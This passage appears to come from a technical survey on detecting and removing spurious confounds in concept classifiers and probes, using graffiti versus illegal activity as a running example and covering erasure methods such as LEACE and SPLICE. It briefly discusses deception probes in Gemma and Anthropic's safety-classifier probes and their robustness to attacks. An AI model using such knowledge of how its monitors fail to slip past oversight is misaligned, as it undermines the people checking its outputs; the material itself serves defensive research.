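The classifier predicted none of the absent classes before the team added the suspects. The fire-truck result is the clearest, since the classifier switched almost every picture to a single class that the picture didn't show. The result for the Bernese mountain dog is harder to interpret because the classifier labeled more than half of the pictures as neither the dog nor the lobster. ImageNet has a class for carbonara, for example, so some of these predictions may be reasonable responses to the pasta.

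The firemen also affected networks trained on ImageNet without CLIP. In the main comparison, ten such networks recognised every peafowl pictured alone, but only between 5% and 82% of those pictured with firemen. This suggests that the association comes from ImageNet, where firefighters often appear with their trucks. Some of the drop could come from adding people of any kind. Pictures of peafowl with people in ordinary clothes would test this.

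A suspected confound can be real and still have a small effect. In doctors' notes on chest X-rays, BEE linked the phrase "chest examination" to the label "no finding". Adding the phrase to every note reduced the classifier's recall for notes with a finding by 2.2%. That may matter in a hospital, but it is much smaller than the effect in the firemen example.

BEE can only propose phrases that appear in the captions, so it misses anything the captioning model leaves out. It also depends on the filter to remove words that are truly related to the label. The confounds it suggests for offensive comments include "troll" and "hate", which arguably are related.

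The score also uses only the final weights, so a phrase that was close to the class name from the start can rank high even if training never moved the weights towards it. Subtracting the same score computed with the initial weights would correct for this. For "illegal activity", this would help separate what the concept dataset added from what CLIP already associated with those words. Păduraru and colleagues consider this separation an open problem.

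### Inspecting the features behind a probe

BEE doesn't work directly for a probe on the middle layers of a language model, where the class name has no ready-made vector in the same space. A sparse autoencoder offers another way to find suspects. It learns a large set of directions d_i, called features, and approximates each activation h by a sum of a few of them with strengths f_i. The score of a linear probe with weights w then splits into one contribution per feature:

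$$w\cdot h\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

Developers can use an autoencoder to look up the features that contribute most to the classifier and read a short description of each. A language model usually writes these descriptions from texts in which the feature is strongly active. The autoencoder must be trained on the same layer of the same model as the classifier.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this on 113 classification tasks, picking out the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. In one task, distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's, a single feature reached an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The team then checked the data and found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In another task,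 the best feature for recognising headlines from Barack Obama's presidency responded to strings of numbers.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found the punctuation problem without the autoencoder. They ran an ordinary logistic-regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it gave punctuation the highest scores. Anyone with a probe can run this check. But an autoencoder splits the probe's score into parts, so it could reveal a second confound that the strongest one would otherwise hide.

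The descriptions can be wrong. One feature recognised Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A developer who relied on the description would mistake a good feature for a confound. Even a correct description can be incomplete. A feature for mentions of living rooms reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

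Ranking features only by w·d_i, which is how well each one lines up with the probe, can miss those that contribute most to its score. Like a list of nearest tokens, this ranking ignores strength. A feature with an alignment of .9 and an average strength of .1 adds only .09 to the score, while one with an alignment of .3 and a strength of 2 adds .6. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B. When they selected 16 features by alignment and strength together, only three were among the 16 best aligned. Removing the selected features shifted the probe's score by 40%, compared with 16% for the best-aligned features.

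The result can even depend on a setting that barely affects accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes for the same task with different penalties on large weights. All of them reached at least 98% training accuracy, but the probe without a penalty and the one with the heaviest penalty shared only about 4 of their top 30 features. Researchers should therefore inspect the exact probe they will use.

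A feature may respond to a few words even if its description is convincing. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) checks for this by inserting the three tokens that activate a feature most into unrelated text. It treats a large rise in the feature's strength as a sign that the tokens alone can activate it. Tiwari and colleagues report that the study found that supposed reasoning features often reflect words that accompany reasoning. The same check would show whether a feature labelled "crime" responds to "graffiti" in a text about an art class.

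### Control tasks

A probe can also do well by memorising its training examples, without using any general feature. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how easily it can do this. Their main task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, with 45 labels in all. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in all sentences. A probe can only learn these labels by recognising each word and remembering its label. The difference in accuracy is the probe's selectivity:

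$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on control labels}$$

A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the control labels, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real labels but also 92.8% on the control labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. It could therefore have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words. For a concept dataset built from templates, the equivalent control is to give each template a random label and test the probe on new sentences from the same templates.

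Low selectivity can come from the representation as well as the probe, because a representation that makes words easy to tell apart also makes their random labels easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts as probes. The method reached 74.5% accuracy on control labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones, although other tests suggested that it was highly selective. The paper therefore questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone.

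High selectivity doesn't rule out a confound either, although the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. Suppose half of the pictures in a dataset have painted walls, and the label "illegal" matches the presence of paint in 90% of all pictures. A probe that detects only paint is right 90% of the time. If every picture gets a random label instead, the probe is right about half the time on new pictures. Its selectivity is therefore 40 points, even though all it has learned about illegality is that it goes with paint.

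A control task built around the suspected confound is more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will produce the right result when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. Its control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as informative as before. All 50 main probes did better than their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, so they had learned something besides position.

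The same idea works for paint. Suppose the label "illegal" applies to 180 of 200 pictures with painted walls and 20 of 200 pictures without them. Shuffling the labels within each group of 200 keeps these numbers the same but removes every other link between picture and label. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can reach 90% accuracy by detecting paint. If the probe trained on the original labels also reaches 90%, it has probably learned little else. If it reaches 97%, it has learned something more, but it may still depend on paint for most of its decisions.

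### Swapping, deleting and adding the suspect

The most direct test is to take a set of texts, change only the word suspected of being a confound, and measure the average change in the classifier's score and the share of its decisions that change. The edit must not change the correct label. For example, deleting "without permission" from a sentence about a mural changes the correct label, so a different output would not be an error.

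Deleting a word also makes a text shorter and often ungrammatical, which can affect the score. Deleting an unimportant word from the same texts shows roughly how large that effect is. If deleting "mural" lowers the average score by .30 and deleting "Tuesday" lowers it by .02, about .28 of the drop is due to the word "mural" itself.

The result of replacing a word depends on the new word. If replacing "mural" with "street art" leaves the score unchanged but replacing it with "awning" lowers it, the classifier responds to the theme of painted walls rather than the word itself. A developer who tried only "street art" would wrongly rule out a confound. Similarly, if a text contains "mural", "spray" and "paint", the score may stay high after one is removed because the others remain, so it is better to change all the theme's words at once.

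Adding a suspected confound to texts or pictures that lack it tests whether it is enough to raise the score. Păduraru and colleagues added "chest examination" to the doctors' notes and firemen to the generated pictures. Changing only one thing is harder in pictures, since a generator may also make the peafowl smaller or move it to a street. Someone has to compare the pictures before and after, or they may attribute a change in score to the firemen when the cause is that the peafowl is harder to see.

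### Changing the activations

Some confounds, such as the style of the language model that wrote the positive examples, are spread over the whole text and can't be removed by deleting a word. One can instead estimate a direction g for the suspected confound, for example by subtracting average activations for texts without the style from those for texts with it. As in Mateos Salles's account of added tokens, adding ε times this direction to an activation changes a linear classifier's score by ε(w·g), whatever the input, so the change can be calculated without an experiment. It is harder to choose a realistic g and ε. If g is the difference between the two averages, then ε = 1 corresponds to the typical effect of the confound. But if the suspected confound is paint, and most of the painted walls are in cities and the plain ones in villages, g will include cities as well, and the test will overstate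 or understate the effect of paint. The averages should therefore come from examples that are otherwise as similar as possible.

If a suspected confound has its own sparse-autoencoder features, one can remove those features instead. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a test that finds the features whose average strength differs most between examples with and without a spurious attribute. The test then removes them from a deliberately biased probe and measures how far this closes the gap between that probe and one trained on unconfounded data. If removing the features changes nothing, either the probe doesn't use the attribute or the autoencoder hasn't isolated it.

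Another test is to perturb a language model's activations and measure the change in the model's own output instead of the classifier's. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that small perturbations of real activations have little effect on the output. A smaller perturbation is enough to change the output when it points towards another real activation than when it points in a random direction. If a small perturbation along a concept vector changes the output, that is therefore some evidence that the model uses that direction. The strength of this evidence depends on the baseline used for comparison. According to *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, the errors left by sparse autoencoders had seemed to affect the output far too strongly, but this anomaly disappeared when the perturbations were compared with a better baseline.

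A model can use quite different features from those a probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma to answer deceptively, removed directions from its activations, and counted how often its true-or-false answer changed. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model does use that direction. Removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe changed only 6.8%, while removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed 12.1%. Removing random features changed 0.7%. The study covers one layer of one model, so the figures may differ for other layers and models.

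Explaining a classifier's false alarms requires examining the classifier's response rather than the language model's. A probe may rely on a graffiti feature that the language model doesn't use to determine whether something is legal. The false alarms then come from the probe and its training data, and the model's own answers may be fine.

### A full test for graffiti

Suppose the searches above suggest that a text classifier for illegal activity may rely on the word "graffiti". Deleting the word would show whether the classifier uses it, but not how strongly the classifier responds to the word compared with the offence. That comparison requires four groups of sentences, so that the use of paint and the owner's permission vary independently. In the first group, a woman sprays a picture on a bakery's wall without the owner's permission. In the second, she does so at the owner's request. In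 the third, she takes a hammer to the wall without permission, and in the fourth, she does so at the owner's request. Each group also includes sentences about other buildings, people and kinds of damage.

Suppose the classifier flags these shares of the sentences (the numbers are invented):

| | Without permission | With permission |
|---|---|---|
| Paint | .92 | .61 |
| No paint | .55 | .03 |

A perfect classifier would flag everything in the first column and nothing in the second. To find the average effect of paint, one compares the two rows within each column:

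$$\frac{(.92-.55)+(.61-.03)}{2}=\frac{.37+.58}{2}=.475$$

For missing permission, one compares the two columns within each row:

$$\frac{(.92-.61)+(.55-.03)}{2}=\frac{.31+.52}{2}=.415$$

The classifier responds to both paint and the offence, but more to paint. It flags 61% of authorised paintings, compared with 55% of cases where someone damages a wall without permission and without paint. The difference between these two cells, 6 percentage points, equals the difference between the average effects of paint and of the offence, because the other two cells cancel out.

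A test on only the first column, the unauthorised acts, might have made the effect of paint seem harmless, because paint raises the flag rate by .37 but all of these sentences should be flagged. Among authorised acts, paint raises the rate by .58, and every additional flag is a false alarm. A test on only the first row would show that the classifier distinguishes authorised from unauthorised painting, but not how many unauthorised acts it misses when no paint is involved.

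With 200 independent sentences in each cell, the standard error of the paint effect is about .03, so an effect of .475 is too large to be due to chance. But the .06 difference between the paint and permission effects has a standard error of about .05, so it would be weak evidence that paint matters more than permission. The difference would reach two standard errors with about 540 sentences per cell. The sentences should come from many templates and express permission in different ways, since the classifier might respond to the word "without" rather than to its meaning.

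Photographs rarely show whether a painting was authorised, so an image classifier would flag authorised and unauthorised paintings at about the same rate. The test can still measure how paint affects the classifier's output on pictures of lawful scenes, and this effect causes the false alarms for legal murals.

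## Removing confounds from a concept classifier

If the test in the previous section shows that a classifier responds to paint as well as to offences, its developer can change the training data, the training objective, the representation the classifier uses, or the way it combines scores. Each change has a drawback, usually that it needs extra labels or makes the classifier miss more offences. Rerunning the four-group test shows whether a change worked.

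### Balancing the data

The earlier set of 400 pictures, in which paint matches the label "illegal" 90% of the time, has 180 pictures with both paint and an offence, 20 with only paint, 20 with only an offence and 180 with neither. The simplest way to remove the correlation between paint and the label is to discard pictures until each group has 20, but this leaves only 80 of the 400.

Weighting keeps all the pictures and makes those in the small groups count for more. To give each group the same total weight, each picture in a large group gets a weight of 0.56 and each picture in a small group a weight of 5. The weighted set is still worth less than 400 ordinary pictures, because a few of them now have a great deal of influence. A standard formula gives its effective size:

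$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{400^2}{360\times0.56^2+40\times5^2}\approx144$$

A developer has to balance the combinations of label and confound. Balancing the labels alone can make a confound worse, as it probably did for the word "gay" in the toxicity data that Chew and colleagues used. Balancing paint also doesn't remove other confounds. If most of the pictures of offences come from cities, a classifier can still use the city to predict the label.

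Training on balanced data also lowers accuracy on pictures with the original mix, because the classifier doesn't use paint, which alone predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in those pictures. The loss is worth accepting if the classifier will be used in cities with many legal murals, but possibly not elsewhere.

### Adding counterexamples

A developer can also add examples that contradict the confound. Suppose that 45 of the 50 training texts with the word "mural" have the label "illegal". If the developer adds 40 texts about commissioned murals with the label "legal", each label applies to 45 of the 90 texts, so the word no longer predicts either label.

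Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, recommend a stricter method. For each training text, a person or a set of rules produces a second version that breaks the spurious correlation and keeps the rest of the meaning. The developer then trains the classifier to represent both versions the same way. With good pairs, this shouldn't remove anything the task needs, but it removes the confound only to the extent that the new examples cover it.

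The new texts should express permission in many ways. If all 40 contain the word "commissioned", the classifier may learn that the word means legal and then miss a commissioned arson. Some texts about offences should contain the words used to express permission. The new texts should also include offences without paint, because murals labelled "legal" don't help the classifier recognise a burglary.

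There is encouraging but limited evidence on how many counterexamples are enough. In Mateos Salles's experiments with coloured patches, a classifier fine-tuned with LoRA was almost as accurate on pictures without patches once a quarter of the training pictures in the affected class had none. Real confounds are less uniform than a coloured patch, so they may need more counterexamples. Adding examples to only one class can also increase errors. Li and Liu's prompt-injection filter produced more false alarms after they added attacks in new formats without adding harmless texts in the same formats.

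For images, counterexamples force a choice between false negatives and false positives. If 45 unauthorised murals and 45 authorised ones look alike, the best a classifier can do is give all 90 a probability of about one half. It then misses the illegal murals if the threshold is above one half, and flags all 90, including the legal ones, if the threshold is below.

### Training for the worst group

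Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so small groups have little influence. Group-robust training minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\left(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\right)$$

The loss ℓ measures how wrong the classifier f is on one example, θ stands for its weights, and n_g is the number of examples in group g. The 400 pictures fall into four groups, one for each combination of paint and offence.

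A classifier that relies on paint alone is wrong about all 40 pictures in the small groups and none of the others, so its average error is 10% and its worst-group error is 100%. A classifier that detects the offence itself but is wrong about 15% of every group has an average error and a worst-group error of 15%. If the loss is the error rate, ordinary training selects the first classifier because it minimises average error. Group-robust training minimises worst-group error instead, so it selects the second.

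In this example, the method lowers average accuracy by five points. It also needs a paint label for every training picture, unlike the penalties that kept a fine-tuned model close to its starting point. It protects only the groups that the developer has defined. A large network may also memorise all 400 pictures, in which case the training loss is near zero in every group and the objective has nothing left to correct.

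Kumar and colleagues use the small groups to measure how much a classifier depends on a confound. They divide its accuracy on those groups by the accuracy of a clean classifier, one that doesn't use the confound:

$$\psi(f)=\left|1-\frac{\text{Acc}^f(\text{small groups})}{\text{Acc}^*(\text{small groups})}\right|$$

If the classifier correctly labels 60% of the legal murals and paint-free offences and a clean classifier correctly labels 90%, the score is 0.33. The clean classifier is trained on data in which the confound never varies, such as pictures that all contain paint.

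### Retraining only the last layer

Retraining a whole model is expensive, and often unnecessary if its internal vectors still contain the right information. One can keep the encoder h as it is and fit a new last layer w on a small balanced set B:

$$\min_w\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\ell\left(w\cdot h(x),y\right)+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

The last term keeps the weights small, which matters when B has fewer examples than h has entries. If the model's vectors have 768 entries, the classifier has only 768 weights and a threshold to learn.

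Chew and colleagues did this with the model that had learned to rely on "book" and "movie", and recovered about five sixths of the accuracy it had lost on the difficult reviews. The biased training may have damaged some of the information or left it in a form that a linear layer can't use.

A probe on a frozen model is only a last layer, so this remedy is the same as retraining the probe on balanced data. It is probably the first thing to try.

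### Projecting out the confound

Some developers can't retrain the classifier, or want to protect every classifier that will use the same vectors. They can try linear erasure, which removes the confound's direction from the vectors themselves. If g is that direction, with length 1, the projection is

$$h'=h-(h\cdot g)\,g$$

Applying a fixed classifier w to the projected vectors gives the same scores as applying w − (w·g)g to the original vectors, so the projection's effect is visible in the weights.

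Suppose that vectors have two entries, the first for an offence and the second for paint, and that a classifier weighs them equally, w = (1, 1). The true paint direction is (0, 1). Projecting it out leaves (1, 0), a classifier that depends on the offence alone. Now suppose the developer estimates the paint direction as (0.6, 0.8). The dot product with w is 1.4, and the projection leaves

$$(1,1)-1.4\,(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.16,\,-0.12)$$

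The classifier has lost 84% of its weight on the offence, and paint now counts as a sign of innocence. These are the scores for the four kinds of picture:

| Picture | Before projection | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised painting | 2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Unauthorised damage without paint | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Commissioned mural | 1 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Ordinary lawful scene | 0 | 0 | 0 |

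With a threshold of 0.5, the last classifier flags nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would still separate offences from lawful scenes, but only because the example has no noise. The distance between unauthorised painting and an ordinary scene, relative to the length of the weight vector, is a fifth of what it is with the correct projection.

An estimate as bad as (0.6, 0.8) is not unusual. Suppose someone estimates the paint direction from the 400 pictures by subtracting the average of those without paint from the average of those with it. Of the pictures with paint, 90% show an offence, compared with 10% of the others, so the difference is (0.8, 1), or (0.62, 0.78) when scaled to length 1. The estimate is wrong because paint and offences occur together in the data, which is also why the classifier learned to rely on paint.

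### Why removal with probes is unreliable

An early method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a linear probe to detect the confound and projects out the probe's direction. It then trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until a probe can no longer detect the confound.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this can fail even under favourable conditions. They assume that the confound has its own entries in the vector, separate from the task's, and that a probe can detect the confound perfectly from these entries alone. The probe may still use the task's entries. Their proof is for probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. If the task's entries help separate those examples, putting some weight on these entries widens the margin, so the trained probe uses them even though they can't improve its accuracy.

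In the two-dimensional example, the only direction left after the first projection is (0.8, −0.6), which still contains paint. The next probe detects paint there, and projecting out that direction leaves nothing. Real vectors have more dimensions, so the process takes longer.

Kumar and colleagues tested confound removal on classifiers that didn't use the confound to begin with, so removing it should have changed nothing. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the confound was negation words such as "nobody" and "never". Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. On two collections of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the confound, accuracy fell below 60%.

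Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem, because the first projections mix the confound into the entries needed for the task. In an artificial dataset, the task was to spot number words and the confound was sentence length. When the two labels agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop at the 27th iteration. By then, changing the length of a sentence shifted the predicted probability by about 25%, more than it did before INLP.

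In these experiments, erasing a concept from a model's vectors lowered accuracy even though the classifiers weren't using the concept. So a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model was using the erased concept, though some researchers take it as evidence of this when they test for confounds.

The same paper tested adversarial removal, in which a model learns its task while also learning to make a probe for the confound fail. For negation, this reduced the model's dependence on the confound, but much of it remained. On the other three datasets, adversarial removal did not significantly improve on ordinary training.

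### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) removes the need to train a series of probes. It builds on a proof that linear classifiers cannot detect a concept if and only if examples with and without it have the same average vector. When the averages are equal, no linear predictor can do better than giving every input the same answer. This holds for any convex loss, which includes common ones such as the logistic regression loss.

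Many projections make the averages equal, and *LEACE* derives the one that changes the vectors least. For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula comes to

$$r(x)=x-\delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

Here μ is the average of all the vectors, δ is the difference between the average vectors with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors' entries vary together. The method rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, projects out the concept's direction, and then undoes the rescaling. Because of the rescaling, the overall projection usually isn't the right-angled one used above.

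The guarantee is exact only for the data used to compute the averages, so a probe may do slightly better than chance on new data. It also covers only linear classifiers, so a network with several layers may still detect the concept.

In the example, LEACE does what it promises and still doesn't give the developer what they want. Let o be 1 if a picture shows an offence and p be 1 if it shows paint. The formula makes the paint entry 0.5 for every picture and changes the offence entry to

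$$o-0.8\,(p-0.5)$$

Unauthorised painting now has the value 0.6, unauthorised damage without paint 1.4, a commissioned mural −0.4 and an ordinary scene 0.4. The average is 0.5 both with and without paint, as the guarantee requires. But paint again counts as evidence of innocence, and the two largest groups, unauthorised paintings and ordinary scenes, are only 0.2 apart instead of 1. The guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear classifiers, which can identify every painted wall by checking whether the value is 0.6 or −0.4.

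### Later replies

This problem doesn't come from poor estimation, so a better estimate can't fix it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that the problem is unavoidable whenever the task and the confound are correlated. A short calculation with the 400 pictures shows why. Suppose paint makes no difference among pictures with the same label, so that all offences have the average m₁ and all lawful scenes have the average m₀. The averages with and without paint then differ by

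$$(0.9\,m_1+0.1\,m_0)-(0.1\,m_1+0.9\,m_0)=0.8\,(m_1-m_0)$$

LEACE requires this difference to be zero, so m₁ and m₀ must be equal. But then no linear classifier can detect an offence. So a representation that keeps some linear signal about offences can hide paint either overall or among pictures with the same label, but not both.

He et al. study privacy in shared medical images, but a concept classifier also needs the confound hidden within each label. A mural shouldn't change the score of a lawful scene, but it doesn't matter if someone who knows the scene's label can guess that it probably contains paint. Their method, TC-LEACE, removes the differences the confound makes within each label. In the example, it removes the direction (0, 1) and leaves the offence entry unchanged.

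They tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube. After ordinary LEACE, trying to detect the tubes worked less well than guessing from the diagnosis, which makes the erasure look successful. But the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and within a diagnosis the tubes were not much easier to detect than after LEACE. The method needs labels for both the task and the confound, including enough examples in the small groups, and only 20 of the 400 pictures are lawful scenes with paint.

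Another approach is to preserve information about the task explicitly. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduce SPLICE, which adds a second condition to LEACE so that the vectors' covariance with the task label stays the same. They tested it on biographies, with "professor" as the task label and gender as the confound, using test data in which the two were uncorrelated. As the correlation in the training data grew, SPLICE outperformed LEACE in both overall and worst-group accuracy.

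However, they also prove that SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if one then fits a new linear classifier without a penalty on its weights. Both remove the same direction, and the new classifier can undo any difference in how they stretch the rest. In the example, both leave only the combination o − 0.8p. SPLICE can help when the last layer stays fixed or the new one is fitted with a penalty, but it can't restore information that the projection has removed.

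In language models, the last layer usually stays fixed. Holstege and colleagues tried to remove stereotypes about professions from Llama models while keeping facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59 before erasure, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLICE, so both methods removed most of the effect. The multiplier for the factual score was 15.71 before erasure, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLICE.

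SPLICE therefore strengthened the factual signal well beyond its original level in that model. With the fixed classifier w = (1, 1) from the example, SPLICE would make the surviving score, and any noise in it, five times as large as LEACE would. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE can distort the vectors and sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) also describes estimating the confound's directions as difficult, and warns that projecting out the estimate removes information about the task. The easiest precaution is to estimate the paint direction by comparing pictures with the same label. In the example, this gives exactly (0, 1), and the simple projection then works.

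### Switching off selected features

Erasure removes a direction computed from labels for the confound. If a sparse autoencoder is available for the model, a person can instead choose what to remove by reading descriptions of its features. In a method called SHIFT, a person reviews the features that contribute to the classifier's score and switches off those that seem irrelevant to the task. Suppose a text scores 2.4, of which a feature for theft contributes 1.1, one for murals 0.9 and one for city streets 0.4. Switching off the features for murals and city streets leaves a score of 1.1.

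SHIFT doesn't need counterexamples or labels for the confound, so it is useful when no pictures of legal murals are available. But it depends on feature descriptions, which can be wrong, as Kantamneni and colleagues found. A confound may also be spread over many features, or share a feature with the concept. For example, a feature that responds to spray cans matters for both vandalism and legal art, so switching it off would reduce both false alarms and correct detections of vandalism.

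Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, choose the features automatically. They keep the features whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples, set the others to zero, and compute the concept vector from the result. This can remove random noise, but a confound by definition also differs between the two classes. If paint occurs in 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, the method will probably keep the features for paint. It also adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which may include part of a confound.

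The results are mixed even for the intended purpose, which is steering a model's answers. These are some of the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Concept | Difference in means | With 1,000 features kept | Linear probe | With 1,000 features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 38% | 46% | 24% | 12% |
| Sycophancy | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Refusal | 34% | 32% | 32% | 30% |
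| Survival instinct | 14% | 18% | 10% | 4% |

Each rate comes from 50 prompts, so one prompt changes a rate by two percentage points, and most of these differences could be chance. Zhao and colleagues also tried keeping 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 features, and the best number varied by concept. They didn't test whether the new vectors make better classifiers.

### Editing the model's weights

*From Weights to Concepts*, a CVPR 2026 paper, removes unwanted features from CLIP without any pictures. It starts from the matrices that determine what each attention head adds to the image's representation. Singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into simple parts:

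$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part detects one direction, u_i, and writes another, v_i, with a strength of σ_i. The last four layers of the CLIP model have 4,096 of these parts. For each part, an algorithm finds five phrases that describe it, and GPT-5 mini rates how strongly the phrases relate to backgrounds or locations on a scale from 1 to 5. The method sets σ_i to zero for every part that scores 3 or more. This is meant to make CLIP more robust on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds.

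The paper also uses this procedure to make CLIP safer by removing categories such as illegal activity. Parts with a score of 4 or 5 get a strength of zero, and those with a score of 3 get a strength of −1, which reverses their effect. Reversing a part is riskier than setting it to zero, because a part with an original strength of 0.2 would end up five times as strong in the opposite direction.

For graffiti, the weak point is the language model that does the scoring, because it can't be relied on to find a spurious association that it shares. If GPT-5 mini rates the phrases "mural", "street art" and "spray paint" as moderately related to illegal activity, the edit will push CLIP away from murals in general. Editing the weights also affects every use of CLIP, so removing backgrounds to help a bird classifier could harm a classifier that has to recognise streets.

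### Deleting or splitting the graffiti prototypes

Cai and colleagues' system has separate prototypes, so the five that concern graffiti would be easy to delete, but they are the only ones the team placed under "Vandalism". Without them, a prompt about spray-painting a stranger's house would trigger the steering only if it resembled a prototype for break-ins or smuggling, and it might not. Vandalism without paint, such as smashing a bus shelter, already has no prototype of its own.

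Deleting only prototypes 5 and 15, which concern large murals and painting materials, seems a better compromise. Prototype 2 would still cover people spraying, but the classifier might miss finished tags on a train, depending on how close they are to the remaining prototypes.

Deleting a prototype may also have less effect than expected, because a prompt that loses its nearest prototype can match the next nearest. If the system pools the prototypes of all categories, a prompt for a mural might match one of the graffiti prototypes for "hate" instead.

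Splitting the graffiti clusters further wouldn't separate legal from illegal paintings, because k-means groups pictures by appearance. One would have to provide the distinction. For example, a developer could build a prototype q from prompts for commissioned murals and steer a prompt h away from a graffiti prototype p only if

$$\cos(h,p)>\cos(h,q)$$

In an invented example, a prompt for a mural that the town council has paid for might have a similarity of .24 to p and .29 to q, so the system would not intervene. A prompt for a teenager tagging a train at night might have similarities of .27 and .19, so the system would intervene. Nobody seems to have tried this method on the Cai prototypes. It could work for prompts because they can mention permission, but many requests for murals don't.

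### Combining scores from many tokens

A classifier that scores every token of a text has to turn the scores into one decision, and the rule it uses affects how much a single spurious word can distort the result. Two recent studies recommend rules that seem to conflict.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained probes at Anthropic to detect dangerous information about chemical, biological and similar weapons while a model is writing its answer. They average each score with those of the 15 tokens before it:

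$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}z_{t-k}$$

If the word "graffiti" scores 8 in a text about an art class and the 15 tokens around it score −1 each, the average is (8 − 15)/16 = −0.44. With a threshold of zero, the text is not flagged, although the word alone scores far above the threshold. The team combined this averaging with a training loss that gives most weight to the positions where the probe's harm score is highest. Each change reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both worked best. In deployment, they use a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it needs less memory.

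Goldberg and colleagues recommend using only the highest token scores. On three text datasets, this rule reached F1 values of 0.64, 0.70 and 0.45. The best alternative, which scores a single vector representing the whole text, reached 0.55, 0.58 and 0.35. Averaging the token scores and asking the model directly both scored even lower. Detection was usually best when only the top 5–10% of tokens labelled with the concept exceeded the threshold. The other labelled tokens often score no higher than unrelated ones, so including them adds noise. For concepts from sparse autoencoders, however, the choice of threshold made little difference.

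The conflict is smaller than it looks. Anthropic's system stops an answer as soon as the average over any short passage is too high, so it also relies on the highest value, but among passages instead of single tokens. In their main comparison, Goldberg and colleagues tested the highest score against averages over the whole input, but not averages over short passages. Averaging over the whole input would hide a concept that occupies only one sentence or one corner of a picture.

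Longer inputs are also more likely to contain a false spike. If each token has a 0.01% chance of one and the spikes are independent, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 9.5% chance of at least one. A rule based on single tokens therefore needs a higher threshold for longer texts. Averaging over tokens greatly reduces the effect of isolated spikes, but it can miss a concept that depends on one decisive word.

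Neither rule removes a confound that runs through a whole passage. If four of the 16 tokens are words like "mural" and "spray" that score 8, and the others score −1, the average is 1.25 and the text about the art class gets flagged after all. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers they compared it with, possibly because scientific vocabulary raises the probe's score over many consecutive tokens, which averaging can't correct.
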